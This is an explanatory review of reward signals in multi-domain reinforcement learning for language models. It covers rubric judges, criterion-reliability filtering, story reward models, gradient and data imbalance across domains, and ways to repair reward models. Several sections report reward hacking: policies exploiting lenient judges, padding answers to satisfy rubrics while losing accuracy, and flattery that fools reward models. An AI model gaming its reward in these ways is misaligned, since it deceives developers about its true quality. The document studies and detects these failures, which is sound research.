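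HealthBench's scoring rule gives different percentages from the other rule for the same replies. Choosing between the two rules makes no difference when training with GRPO, because both rank the replies to a prompt identically and GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

The judge's accuracy matters. A careless judge may mistake Reply C's remark about doctors for advice to get examined promptly and add 8 points. Reply C then scores 83 percent, the same as Reply A, so training does not favor the more useful reply.

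### Judges that give credit too easily

Scale AI measured how often this happens during training. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. One pair of runs used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and weak model, as the judge, and the other used gpt-oss-120b. The panel of three stronger models then graded the same responses.

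Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated what share of the policy's newly gained credit for meeting criteria was rejected by all three stronger models. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science, so by the end most of the new credit was mistaken. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Medical policies two and four times as large showed the same rise under the weak judge.

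The mistakes fell into three groups. In 36 percent of cases, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion, such as one that asked about bleeding when the criterion required asking about both bleeding and growth. In 35 percent, the judge credited the response with something it hadn't stated, as with Reply C. In 29 percent, it accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in almost the same proportions, so it could still be fooled in the same ways.

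A panel of three leading models is expensive to run throughout training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a warning sign that needs no grader. The policy writes responses with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. As the policy absorbs the rubric's requirements, the difference between the two probabilities shrinks. In all four runs, this measure tracked the panel's scores, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 steps of them. The weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not indicate when to stop training.

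In ordinary training it is hard to tell when a policy began exploiting the judge or which weakness caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a known bias in the judge. They can then see when the policy starts exploiting that bias, and test whether an automated agent can identify that moment from the training logs.

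### Accurate grading against an incomplete rubric

Scale AI also found a problem that a better judge did not solve. It asked the three strong models to compare responses from before and after medical training that used the strong judge. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained one on 78.4 percent when they did not.

On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics help explain this, because about 90 percent of their weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9 percent went to criteria that require the judge to check whether a claim is true or that something is absent. A rubric's author can list what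 a good answer should mention, but can hardly list every way an answer might be wrong or bloated. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6 percent of the first kind of criterion to 42.5 percent, and met slightly fewer of the second.

This evidence is correlational, and the graders without a rubric were language models too. But such graders tend to favour long answers, so that bias is unlikely to explain why these graders preferred the shorter ones.

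The result also complicates the use of HealthBench as an independent check. Under the weak judge, the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, the score kept rising to the end, but this does not prove that the medical answers improved, because HealthBench and the training rubrics share a weakness in their criteria that is separate from the choice of judge. About 76 percent of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics also rewards the presence of something, so a policy that learns to mention more can improve on both while becoming less accurate.

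Someone therefore has to improve the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs its defects before training, as Dai and colleagues did for clinical tasks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but hides a random selection of criteria at each training step. This should make it harder for the policy to tailor responses to particular criteria, but it can't add criteria missing from the rubric.

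### RAR²: testing each criterion before using it

Judges are also inconsistent. When Tencent had GPT-6 Astra, a leading model in late 2026, grade the same 100 finance and law responses four times, the total score changed for 24 of them. With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, it changed for 38. A policy trained on one such grading therefore learns partly from random variation in the judge's scores.

*RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent and several universities, filters out the criteria on which this happens most. The policy writes 16 responses to a prompt and the judge applies every criterion to every response five times. This gives two measurements for each criterion. *Discrimination* is how much the pass rate differs between responses, and *stability* is how consistent the five verdicts on the same response are. Suppose the judge applies three criteria to four of the replies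 about the mole, with these numbers of passes out of five:

| Criterion | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about bleeding or growth | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Has a reassuring tone | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mentions the mole | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The first criterion separates the replies, and the judge mostly gives the same verdicts when it grades them again. The second would have looked just as informative if the judge had graded once and happened to return pass, fail, pass, fail, but repeated grading shows that the differences are probably noise. The verdicts on the third are stable, but every reply passes, so the policy learns nothing from it.

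The method combines the two measurements into one number:

reliability = B / (B + W/K)

B is the variance between responses in their underlying chance of passing, W is the average variance between repeated verdicts on one response, and K is the number of repeats. Simple estimates give a reliability of about 0.91 for the first criterion and 0 for the second. These estimates are rough with only 16 responses, so RAR² uses a statistical model to calculate the probability that a criterion's reliability is at least one half. If that probability is below 55 percent, RAR² drops the criterion for that prompt, unless there is too little evidence against it or its weight is 8 points or more. These exceptions keep RAR² from dropping a critical safety requirement because of noise. The remaining criteria keep their original weights.

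The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with and without this filter. Both versions averaged five gradings, so the difference in scores comes from dropping criteria. Scores are percentages of the available points. The finance and law tasks come from PRBench, a set of tasks that experts in those fields wrote.

| Test | 4B, all criteria | 4B, RAR² | 30B, all criteria | 30B, RAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
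| HealthBench | 46.2 | 49.7 | 69.7 | 74.3 |
| Finance | 37.1 | 40.3 | 48.2 | 53.4 |
| Finance, hard tasks | 24.1 | 26.2 | 39.0 | 41.2 |
| Law | 42.5 | 46.2 | 46.6 | 50.9 |
| Law, hard tasks | 12.2 | 14.3 | 38.4 | 42.2 |

Dropping the same proportion of criteria at random lowered the small model's HealthBench score to 43.1, so the choice of criteria matters. The threshold also matters, since raising it from 55 to 70 percent removed about a quarter of the HealthBench criteria and lowered the score to 44.6, below the score without any filter.

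The same model, gpt-oss-120b, judged responses in both training and testing, a setup that Liu and colleagues' results make suspect. Tencent therefore also asked experts to compare responses from the two small policies without knowing which policy wrote each one. The experts preferred the RAR² policy's response in 72 of 100 HealthBench pairs and the other policy's in 9. In finance and law, they preferred the RAR² policy by 79 to 18. These comparisons are better evidence than the table that the answers really improved.

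However, a more consistent judge can be less accurate. Having the judge always choose its most probable next word made it more consistent, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15 percent. A judge that gives Reply C credit every time would also pass the reliability test, so RAR² removes noise but leaves consistent errors in place.

### Stories and the limits of agreement

It is less clear what makes a judgment of creative writing correct, and general reward models judge it poorly. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) had reward models and judges pick the best of four stories. GPT-4o did best, at 66.3 percent, while a Skywork reward model scored 31.0 percent and several others scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing. The general reward models also tended to prefer machine-written stories to human ones.

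Training on preferences about stories helps. Xia and colleagues trained a reward model on about 100,000 preference pairs, some of which they ranked by readership on literary websites, and it scored 75.0 percent on the benchmark. However, language models voted on most of the benchmark's answers before people checked them, so a high score partly reflects agreement with other models.

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) started from professional judgement instead. At Alibaba, screenwriters chose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter reward model to write an analysis of both stories before choosing one. On 500 new pairs, it agreed with the screenwriters 68.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1 percent, hardly better than guessing, for a conventional reward model of the same size.

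Li and colleagues also trained the same 72-billion-parameter policy with each reward model, keeping the rest of the method the same. Human annotators preferred the policy trained with the analysing reward model 62.7 percent of the time. That policy beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in 59.1 percent of comparisons and lost in 25.4 percent. Developers can therefore improve the reward for storytelling considerably, and a better reward can improve a model's writing.

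How much further this can go depends on how much readers agree. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 77 to 85 percent of comparisons between stories from a rubric-trained model and a baseline. The seven readers in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* agreed on only 53.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. An earlier study with the same scale had found good agreement, but its stories differed much more in quality. Readers probably agree about which stories are bad but disagree about the good ones. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, because one policy's responses to the same prompt tend to be close in quality.

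Some of this disagreement may be carelessness or indifference, since the readers had to choose a story even when they had no preference. More annotators would average that out. But some of it follows a pattern, because individual readers seemed to value the same qualities from one pair to the next. One of the seven chose the reasoning model's story 80 percent of the time and another 37 percent. Seven readers are too few to settle the matter, but experts and lay readers also differ. In one test in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to AI writing 82.7 percent of the time, and lay readers 44.0 percent. The lay readers praised text that flowed well and was easy to follow, while the experts looked at the narrator's perspective and at precise observation of character. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also finds that different kinds of reader value different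 features, which it uses to explain why studies of AI fiction reach opposite verdicts.

A stronger judge can't remove this kind of disagreement, because an expert and a lay reader can prefer different stories without either being wrong. It can reduce errors that a physician could point out, such as crediting medical advice that the response never gave, and Scale AI's stronger judge made far fewer of these. Averaging the two readers' choices would only produce a compromise, as with the psychiatrists' ratings, so the developer has to decide whose taste to train for. Alibaba in effect chose its screenwriters, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their reward model reflects the preferences of those particular people.

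## Unequal update sizes: skew that better rewards do not remove

A developer could fix every judge and rubric and still end up with a model that is stronger in some domains than others. Domains that train together share one set of weights and usually one learning rate, the number that sets how far each update moves the weights. A domain can fall behind because its updates are small, it has few prompts, or its responses take longer to finish. Most of the experiments on these causes used only rule-based rewards, so a learned reward model's errors can't explain their results.

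### Gradients of very different sizes

A task's gradient lists how much a small change to each of the model's weights would raise the reward on that task. Its length, or norm, indicates how strongly the task moves the weights. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured these norms at Meta while training three small models with GRPO: Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2 with 3 billion. One set of runs mixed programming contests, the number game Countdown, competition problems from MATH, and FinQA, which asks questions about financial tables. The other set used only mathematics, mixing basic arithmetic, MATH and the harder DeepScaleR problems. A rule gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 for anything else. Each task was equally likely to supply the next prompt, regardless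 of the size of its dataset.

A gradient computed from one batch is noisy, and the noise inflates its norm, by a lot in a model with billions of weights. Wu and colleagues therefore split each batch in half, computed a gradient from each half, multiplied the two entry by entry and added up the products. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it averages out and leaves an unbiased estimate of the true gradient's squared norm. To save computation, they did this only for the last attention block, after checking on one model that the first and middle blocks gave a similar ranking of tasks.

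In the 7-billion-parameter model, the squared gradient norm for code was up to 15 times that for MATH. Within mathematics, the squared norm for arithmetic was up to 33 times those for the other two tasks. The gradient norms themselves therefore differed by factors of up to about 3.9 and 5.7, so these tasks in effect had very different step sizes.

The cause is unknown. Larger advantages go with larger gradients within a task, but this relationship does not hold across tasks. Prompt length doesn't explain the difference either, since FinQA has long prompts and large gradients, while arithmetic has the shortest prompts and the largest gradients in its set. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in distillation from several teachers. At the start of training, instruction following supplied 94 percent of a small model's combined gradient, although its short answers made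 up only about 1 percent of the tokens.

### Why a large gradient need not mean a large gain

The imbalance would be harmless, even useful, if the tasks with the largest gradients had the most left to learn. An invented example shows why they may not. Suppose the success rate is 1 − 8x² on task A and 1 − 0.5y² on task B, where x and y are two of the model's weights. Training starts at x = 0.25 and y = 1, so the model succeeds half of the time on both. The gradients have sizes 16x = 4 for A and y = 1 for B. Each update moves a weight towards zero by the learning rate times its gradient. With a learning rate of 1/16, the success rates in percent are:

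| Updates | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 56 |
| 5 | 100 | 74 |
| 10 | 100 | 86 |

Both rewards are perfect and both tasks had 50 points to gain, yet a developer who stops after five updates gets a model that is much better at A than at B. Trained alone, task B could use a learning rate of 1 and finish in one update. But at any rate above 1/8, each update moves x past zero and leaves it farther away than before, so A gets worse. If the developer divides A's gradient by four, the shared rate can rise to 1/4. Task A still finishes in one update, and B reaches 97 percent after five.

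A's gradient is larger only because A's success rate is more sensitive to its weight. Wu and colleagues give a general version of this argument. Within one task, the squared gradient should shrink roughly in proportion to the reward still to be gained, but the ratio of squared gradient to remaining reward varies by task. In the example it is 32 for A and 2 for B. Real models are more complicated, because tasks share most of their weights and common optimisers rescale the combined gradient. That rescaling limits the total size of an update but doesn't divide it equally among tasks.

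In one of two tests of the link between gradient and gain, Wu and colleagues compared the average reward over the 75 steps before and after a given point (25 steps in the maths runs). In the 7-billion-parameter model, code had the largest gradients of the four tasks and one of the smallest gains. Arithmetic still had the largest gradients in the second half of training, when it was improving least.

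They also tried giving more prompts to the tasks with larger gradients, while keeping every task at 10 percent or more. If large gradients marked the best opportunities, average accuracy should have risen. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent:

| Test | Equal sampling | Sampling by gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 49.2 | 50.7 |
| Countdown | 59.0 | 53.0 |
| MATH | 71.0 | 69.6 |
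| FinQA | 68.7 | 68.6 |
| **Average, mixed tasks** | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 41.4 | 34.2 |
| MATH | 68.4 | 64.2 |
| Arithmetic | 99.2 | 99.6 |
| **Average, maths tasks** | 69.7 | 66.0 |

The average fell in five of the six combinations of model and task set. The extra training on large-gradient tasks was therefore poorly used. This doesn't show that shrinking those tasks' gradients would help the other tasks much, and Wu and colleagues did not try it.

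In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) tested a similar correction. They trained models on nine kinds of long-document task, each with its own scoring rule, such as exact match or ranking quality. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards on that prompt. They instead divided by the typical spread for the whole task, and gave extra weight to correct answers on hard prompts. The average score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 62.2 to 63.0. Their new training data had already raised it from 53.0 to 62.2 with ordinary GRPO, so in this case the data mattered far more than the correction.

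### Unequal shares of the training data

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on different mixtures of 4,000 prompts, with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The balanced mixture had equal parts of mathematics, factual questions, science questions and film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The maths-heavy mixture was 75 percent mathematics.

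| Test | Balanced | Maths-heavy |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 23.8 | 24.4 |
| GSM8K | 57.9 | 59.0 |
| Film reviews | 89.6 | 87.8 |
| Factual questions | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| Science questions | 47.4 | 46.0 |

Tripling the share of mathematics raised the two mathematics scores by about a point or less and lowered scores in the other domains by one to two points each. These differences are small, but mixtures dominated by each of the other domains also gave the best score in the dominant domain and a lower average than the balanced mixture.

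Their correction, DISCO, multiplies each prompt's rewards by two weights:

log(1 + 1 / domain's share of the data) × 1 / (success rate on the prompt)

In the maths-heavy mixture, the first weight is 0.85 for mathematics and 2.57 for each of the other domains. A film review therefore counts about three times as much as a maths problem, which partly makes up for the mixture having nine times as many maths problems. The second weight is larger for prompts on which the model rarely succeeds. DISCO also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation, a step that would cancel both weights.

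DISCO had the highest average on five of six models, with gains over GRPO of up to 4.4 points. Rebalancing the domains probably explains little of this improvement. When Zhou and colleagues used the domain weight alone on three models, the averages changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +0.7 points. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, most of DISCO's gain came from MATH, where scores rose by 5 to 7 points in every skewed mixture, including the maths-heavy one, in which DISCO reduces the relative weight of mathematics.

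An equal share of the prompts doesn't guarantee an equal share of the update either, because GRPO learns nothing from prompts on which all the responses earn the same reward. With eight attempts per prompt, a task on which the model succeeds 2 percent of the time yields about 15 useful prompts in every 100, while one with a 50 percent success rate yields 99. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by drawing more prompts until each task has its intended number of useful ones. It also shifts weight towards tasks that score low or improve slowly. On nine sets of logic, number and pattern puzzles, accuracy on the weakest task ended 16 points above GRPO's and 6 points above that of DAPO, a GRPO variant that replaces useless prompts without regard to task. Stronger emphasis on the weakest task lowered the average, so the developer still has to choose between similar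 accuracy across tasks and a higher average.

### Domains that finish sooner

Large training runs often don't wait for every response in a batch. The trainer takes responses as they arrive, so faster domains supply more than their intended share. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Apriel-Reasoner*, which covers the training of a 15-billion-parameter model at ServiceNow on five domains with verifiers. Coding responses are often long, and the verifier must run each program in a sandbox, while a maths answer needs only a light check. In the first recorded stretch of training, function calling (writing a valid request to an outside program) supplied 20.5 percent of completed responses instead of the intended 10 percent, and logic puzzles supplied 5.7 percent instead of 15 percent.

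Their sampler adjusts the chance of drawing each domain next:

new weight = target share × (target share / actual share so far)

It keeps the factor in brackets between 0.1 and 10, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the early figures give function calling a weight of 10 × 10/20.5 = 4.9 and logic a weight of 15 × 15/5.7 = 39.5. By step 250, after 683,000 responses, every domain was within 0.05 percentage points of its target.

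Pardinas and colleagues did no matching run without the sampler, so it is unknown how much accuracy it gained. The sampler also counts responses before the trainer discards those with zero advantage, so hard domains can still supply too little of the update. Newer systems have similar problems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that short responses dominate the first batches, and limits how many responses from each dataset can be in progress at once. *MintAct* (2026), which trains an agent to work through visual interfaces, pauses fast domains until slow ones catch up.

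Pardinas and colleagues compared mixtures while keeping the rewards fixed. Their chosen mixture was 40 percent mathematics and 25 percent code, with the rest divided among the other three domains. A model trained on half mathematics and half code saw twice the share of code but scored lower on LiveCodeBench, 67.2 compared with 70.8, presumably because skills from the other domains carried over to code in the chosen mixture. A domain's share of the data therefore doesn't reliably predict how well the model will do in that domain.

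### When one update undoes another

Domains can also interfere with each other. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning largely avoids this. The advantages within a GRPO group add up to zero, so any gradient direction common to all the responses cancels out, which leaves little conflict between the gradients of different tasks.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Step, One Lead* that consecutive updates can undo each other even when gradients computed at the same moment hardly conflict. In 32 repeats, they gave Qwen3-4B one maths update and then one chat update. They scored each repeat for backtracking, which occurs when the chat update raises the probability of tokens that the maths update had just made less likely. They then measured how much the chat update reduced the probability of the model's earlier answers to other maths questions. Backtracking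 correlated with this reduction at 0.40, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.69, while two measures of gradient conflict correlated with it at −0.19 and −0.22. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the interval is wide, the updates changed only 2.5 percent of the model's parameters, and the earlier answers could be wrong, in which case making them less likely does no harm.

Their remedy gives one domain a larger weight than the others in each update. In that domain's responses, it finds the tokens that the previous update made less likely and adds a small penalty against making them more likely again. Lin and colleagues compared it with ordinary GRPO and with the method of *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), which resolves conflicts between gradients separately in each module of the network. All the scores below are percentages for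 Qwen3-30B-A3B, with equal numbers of prompts from the four domains.

| Domain | Before training | GRPO | Gradient surgery | One Step, One Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.1 | 56.3 | 57.6 | 58.2 |
| Code | 33.1 | 26.0 | 38.6 | 45.3 |
| Instruction following | 21.0 | 20.7 | 20.0 | 19.3 |
| Chat | 63.9 | 69.0 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Average | 42.8 | 43.0 | 45.6 | 48.2 |

Coding performance fell by 7 points under GRPO and rose by 12 under the new method, which uses the same rewards. A developer who saw only the GRPO result might have blamed the coding reward. Instruction following ended below its starting point under every method, although programs can check whether a response follows the instructions.

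The advantage nearly vanished on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, where the method averaged 37.4 and GRPO with a small KL penalty averaged 37.0. The method also seems fragile. When Lin and colleagues assigned the penalties at random, the average fell to 18.4, below the untrained model's 22.4.

The order of whole training stages can matter too. *When Domains Interact* (2026) finds that training on mathematics and then science gave the best results in both, while the reverse order substantially hurt both.

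### Telling these causes from a poor reward

A weak domain looks the same in a capability profile whether its reward is inaccurate or its updates are too small. A developer can distinguish the two causes by changing the domain's reward and its weighting one at a time.

Suppose a model gives poor health advice, and the developer doubles the weight of health advice in training without changing its reward. If the weight was too low, both the training reward and physicians' independent ratings should rise. If the reward is at fault, the training reward should rise while the ratings stall or fall, because the model learns to exploit the reward's flaws sooner. Another check is to train on health advice alone. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on each of their four domains separately and then on all four together. Separate training gave clearly better results in mathematics, chat and instruction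 following, and slightly better results in code. Such a gap suggests that the mixture is at fault, provided the domain gets the same number of samples and updates in both runs.

The opposite experiment keeps the prompts and weights the same and replaces the reward. Meta did this in its run without judges, as did Alibaba in its comparison of two reward models for stories. Replacing the reward made a large difference in both cases.

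However, a new reward often changes the weighting as well. A prompt drops out when all its responses get the same score, which happens often with a verifier but almost never with a reward model, so nearly every prompt contributes under a reward model. Replacing a maths verifier with a reward model could therefore increase the influence of mathematics on the update while making its reward less accurate. The Riverside team's divisor for reward model scores also affected the weighting. Keeping the number of prompts constant isn't enough to keep the weighting fixed, so a developer should measure each domain's gradient before and after the change, for example with Wu and colleagues' split batches, and rescale it to match.

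Testing one change at a time can also mislead, because a better reward and a larger weight may work only in combination. In this invented example, the numbers are physicians' ratings of a model's advice out of 100:

| | Current weight | Double weight |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward | 40 | 41 |
| Better reward | 46 | 55 |

Doubling the weight adds one point with the current reward and nine with the better one. A developer who tested the weight before improving the reward would have dropped the idea without learning that it works with a better reward.

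## Finding and repairing a reward model's weak domains

A developer who traces a weak domain to its reward can try to repair the reward model. Adding preference data from more domains may not work, because the domains then compete, as they do when a policy trains on several at once. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) observed this in *RM-OPD* with a *generative reward model*, a language model that writes a critique of two responses and then names the better one. They used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model in three separate runs, on comparisons from maths alone, from maths and code, and from maths, code and safety. Accuracy on the maths part of RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, was 96.4 percent after training on maths alone and 92.6 percent after training on all three domains.

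### One judge from three specialists

RM-OPD, their method, trains a separate specialist for each domain and then combines the specialists in a single "student" model:

1. Three copies of the base model train by reinforcement learning, each on about 25,000 comparisons from one domain. The reward is for naming the labelled winner.
2. The student, a fourth copy, writes eight critiques of each pair of responses.
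3. The specialist for that domain reads each critique and computes how probable it would have made each token.
4. Training makes a token more likely if the specialist gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the specialist gives it a lower one.

The signal for each token is

log(specialist's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the signal is +1.10. If the probabilities are reversed, it is −1.10. This method gives every step of the reasoning its own signal, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives the whole critique one reward for its verdict, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as careful checking.

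This is *on-policy distillation*, meaning that the student learns from text it wrote itself rather than from the specialists' text. The "policy" in the name is the judge, and the method does not use responses from a policy that the judge might later train.

The student sees equal numbers of comparisons from each domain, but its maths critiques are much longer. Maths supplied 63.3 percent of the tokens, code 22.0 percent and safety 14.8 percent. *Domain contribution reweighting* corrects this by multiplying each token's signal by

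domain's target share / domain's actual share of the tokens

With a target of one third each, the weights are 0.53 for maths, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety. This applies to the grader the kind of balancing that the previous section described for policies. The correction is probably incomplete, because the method computes the shares separately for each small group of critiques it processes together, and a group with critiques from only one domain gets a weight of 1.

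### What the reweighting changed

The table gives average accuracy over four tests in each domain, in percent.

| Judge | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on all three domains | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| Specialist for each domain | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| RM-OPD without reweighting | 86.1 | 70.4 | 76.1 |
| RM-OPD with reweighting | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 |

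Performance on maths barely dropped when its share of the training signal fell by nearly half, so the original share was probably larger than necessary. The method needed the reweighting to beat ordinary mixed training on code.

The gain on code is less certain than it appears from the averages. About 70 percent of it comes from JudgeBench, where accuracy rose from 58.9 to 68.5 percent, a difference of only seven of the 73 code items. On Themis, the largest code test, with 8,866 comparisons, accuracy fell from 71.4 to 71.3 percent. When all the code comparisons are pooled, the gain is about half a percentage point. The result for safety is more convincing because accuracy improved on all four tests, including RewardBench 2, where it rose from 64.0 to 70.2 percent.

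Code also remained a weak domain. On RM-Bench, the repaired judge chose the better program 60.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A second version, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scored 53.4 percent. Combining specialists helps little if none of them is good at the task, and this version's code specialist scored only 56.4 percent.

In one of Su and colleagues' examples, a judge compares two programs meant to multiply the odd digits of a number and return 0 if there are none. One program returns 0 whenever the product is 1, so it fails on the number 1. The judge from mixed training preferred this program because it was shorter. The RM-OPD judge worked through an example in the prompt, found the bug and chose the other program, although it wrongly wrote in its critique that the faulty program handles the number 11. Running the program on the prompt's first example would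 also have exposed the bug, so a better code judge is mainly useful for qualities that tests miss.

Evidence on open-ended tasks is mixed. The repaired judge scored 5.3 points higher than the judge from mixed training on one creative writing test and 2.8 points lower on another.

Su and colleagues tested the judge only on benchmarks and did not train a policy on it, so their method addresses the misranking of ordinary responses, but its effect on reward hacking is unknown. A more accurate judge may not produce a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), judges that reasoned before answering were generally more accurate on ordinary comparisons than judges that answered immediately. But policies trained on the judges that answered immediately usually stayed better, as scored by a separate judge that stood in for true quality. The two kinds of judge also differed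 in their training, so the cause is unclear.

### Asking a stronger judge about unfamiliar cases

Another approach keeps the reward model but sends the cases it is unsure about to a stronger judge. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 comparisons and added an estimate of how far each new pair of responses lies from that training data. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 judges the pair instead. They use this estimate rather than the gap between the two scores because familiar responses may score closely just because people disagree about which is better, and a stronger judge can't settle that disagreement.

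The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench in percent, and the time that all 11,943 comparisons took.

| Pairs sent to R1 | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1 | 59.5 | 54.2 | 91.2 | 518 |
| Most uncertain 10.7% | 69.6 | 64.9 | 59.7 | 92.0 | 1,113 |
| Most uncertain 44.1% | 73.2 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 92.7 | 3,007 |
| Random 44.1% | 70.1 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 91.6 | 2,615 |
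| All | 76.8 | 95.7 | 87.8 | 92.0 | 5,642 |

Sending R1 the uncertain pairs works better than sending it random ones, though it takes longer because R1 needs more time on hard pairs. But the large gains are in maths and code, where a developer can often use a verifier instead. Chat improved by only 6 points. Routing can repair a domain only if the stronger judge is much better in it, and R1 scored just 76.8 on chat when it judged every pair.

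Xu and colleagues also trained policies with this system. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage was its average margin over the other three. Without R1, the trained policy scored 28.1 percent on Arena-Hard. Sending the most uncertain 18.3 percent of comparisons to R1 raised the score to 29.8, while sending a similar share at random gave 28.5. These differences are small enough to be noise. When R1 judged a random 6.4 percent of comparisons, the policy scored 26.5, lower than without R1.

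Routing can correct misrankings, and it may also limit reward hacking, because a policy that drifts towards strange responses will trigger more calls to the stronger judge. It gives less protection against familiar tricks such as flattery. A flattering reply may closely resemble the training data, in which case the reward model overrates it and doesn't trigger a call. The policy can also learn to exploit the stronger judge. The training run was a single pass through about 20,000 prompts, which may be too short to reveal either problem.

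### Transferring preferences to a domain without labels

Both of these repairs need a good grader or good labels in the weak domain. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents a method, DIAL, that needs only unlabelled responses there, along with labelled comparisons from another domain. DIAL gives one language model two outputs. The first is a reward, trained on the labelled comparisons. The second, the critic, is trained to distinguish the two domains using the model's internal representation of each response. Training also adjusts the representation until the critic can no longer distinguish them, in the hope that whatever separates good responses from bad in one domain will then separate them in the other.

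Wu and Choudhury derive a bound for this:

error in the new domain ≤ error in the labelled domain + (K / 2) × distance between the domains

Here K limits how sharply the reward can change between similar responses, and the Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to turn one collection of responses into the other. Training is designed to reduce both terms on the right. The argument also depends on the same qualities making a response good in both domains.

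The table compares DIAL with a reward model trained only on the labelled domain and with one trained using labels from the new domain. The first three rows give accuracy in percent, and the last gives the correlation with human scores.

| Labelled domain → new domain | Labelled domain only | DIAL | Labels in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice, English → Korean | 60 | 68 | 69 |
| Legal advice, formal → informal | 71 | 76 | 77 |
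| Safety, 10 comparisons → full dataset | 85 | 92 | 100 |
| Short arguments → whole essays | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

DIAL works nearly as well as training on real labels when the new domain has the same content in another language or style. It helps much less in moving from short arguments to whole essays, and code and health advice differ from each other even more than those do. The legal results measure which answers Reddit users preferred, not which were legally sound, so DIAL would also transfer any preference they had for confident but wrong advice.

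DIAL can also address the loss of reward model accuracy as a policy changes, by treating the policy's latest responses as the new domain. Wu and Choudhury trained a small policy with PPO on 227 prompts that test whether it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. After each pass, they adapted the reward model to the policy's new responses. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. But DIAL could backfire if the policy has already learned to exploit the reward, because making its responses look like ordinary ones may hide what is wrong with them.

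*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) deals with the same drift by retraining the reward model on its original comparisons, giving more weight to responses the current policy is likely to write. Doing this every few updates improved policies for summarisation and chat. The method needs no new labels, but it can't teach the reward model about responses unlike any in the original data.

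### An audit by domain

To choose among these repairs, a developer has to know where the reward fails and when. An audit could work as follows:

1. Before training, the policy writes pairs of responses to a few hundred prompts in each domain. A trusted grader picks the better one, and the developer counts how often the reward agrees.
2. At regular intervals during training, the developer repeats this test and has both graders score new responses to a fixed set of prompts.
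3. In each domain, the developer compares the rise in the reward with the rise in the trusted score.
4. If the reward keeps rising while the trusted score falls, the developer stops training on that domain or reduces its weight.

The test has to use the current policy's responses because public benchmarks can mislead. Shang and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much worse at predicting which reward model would help a policy than accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set. The correlation on RewardBench 2 was negative.

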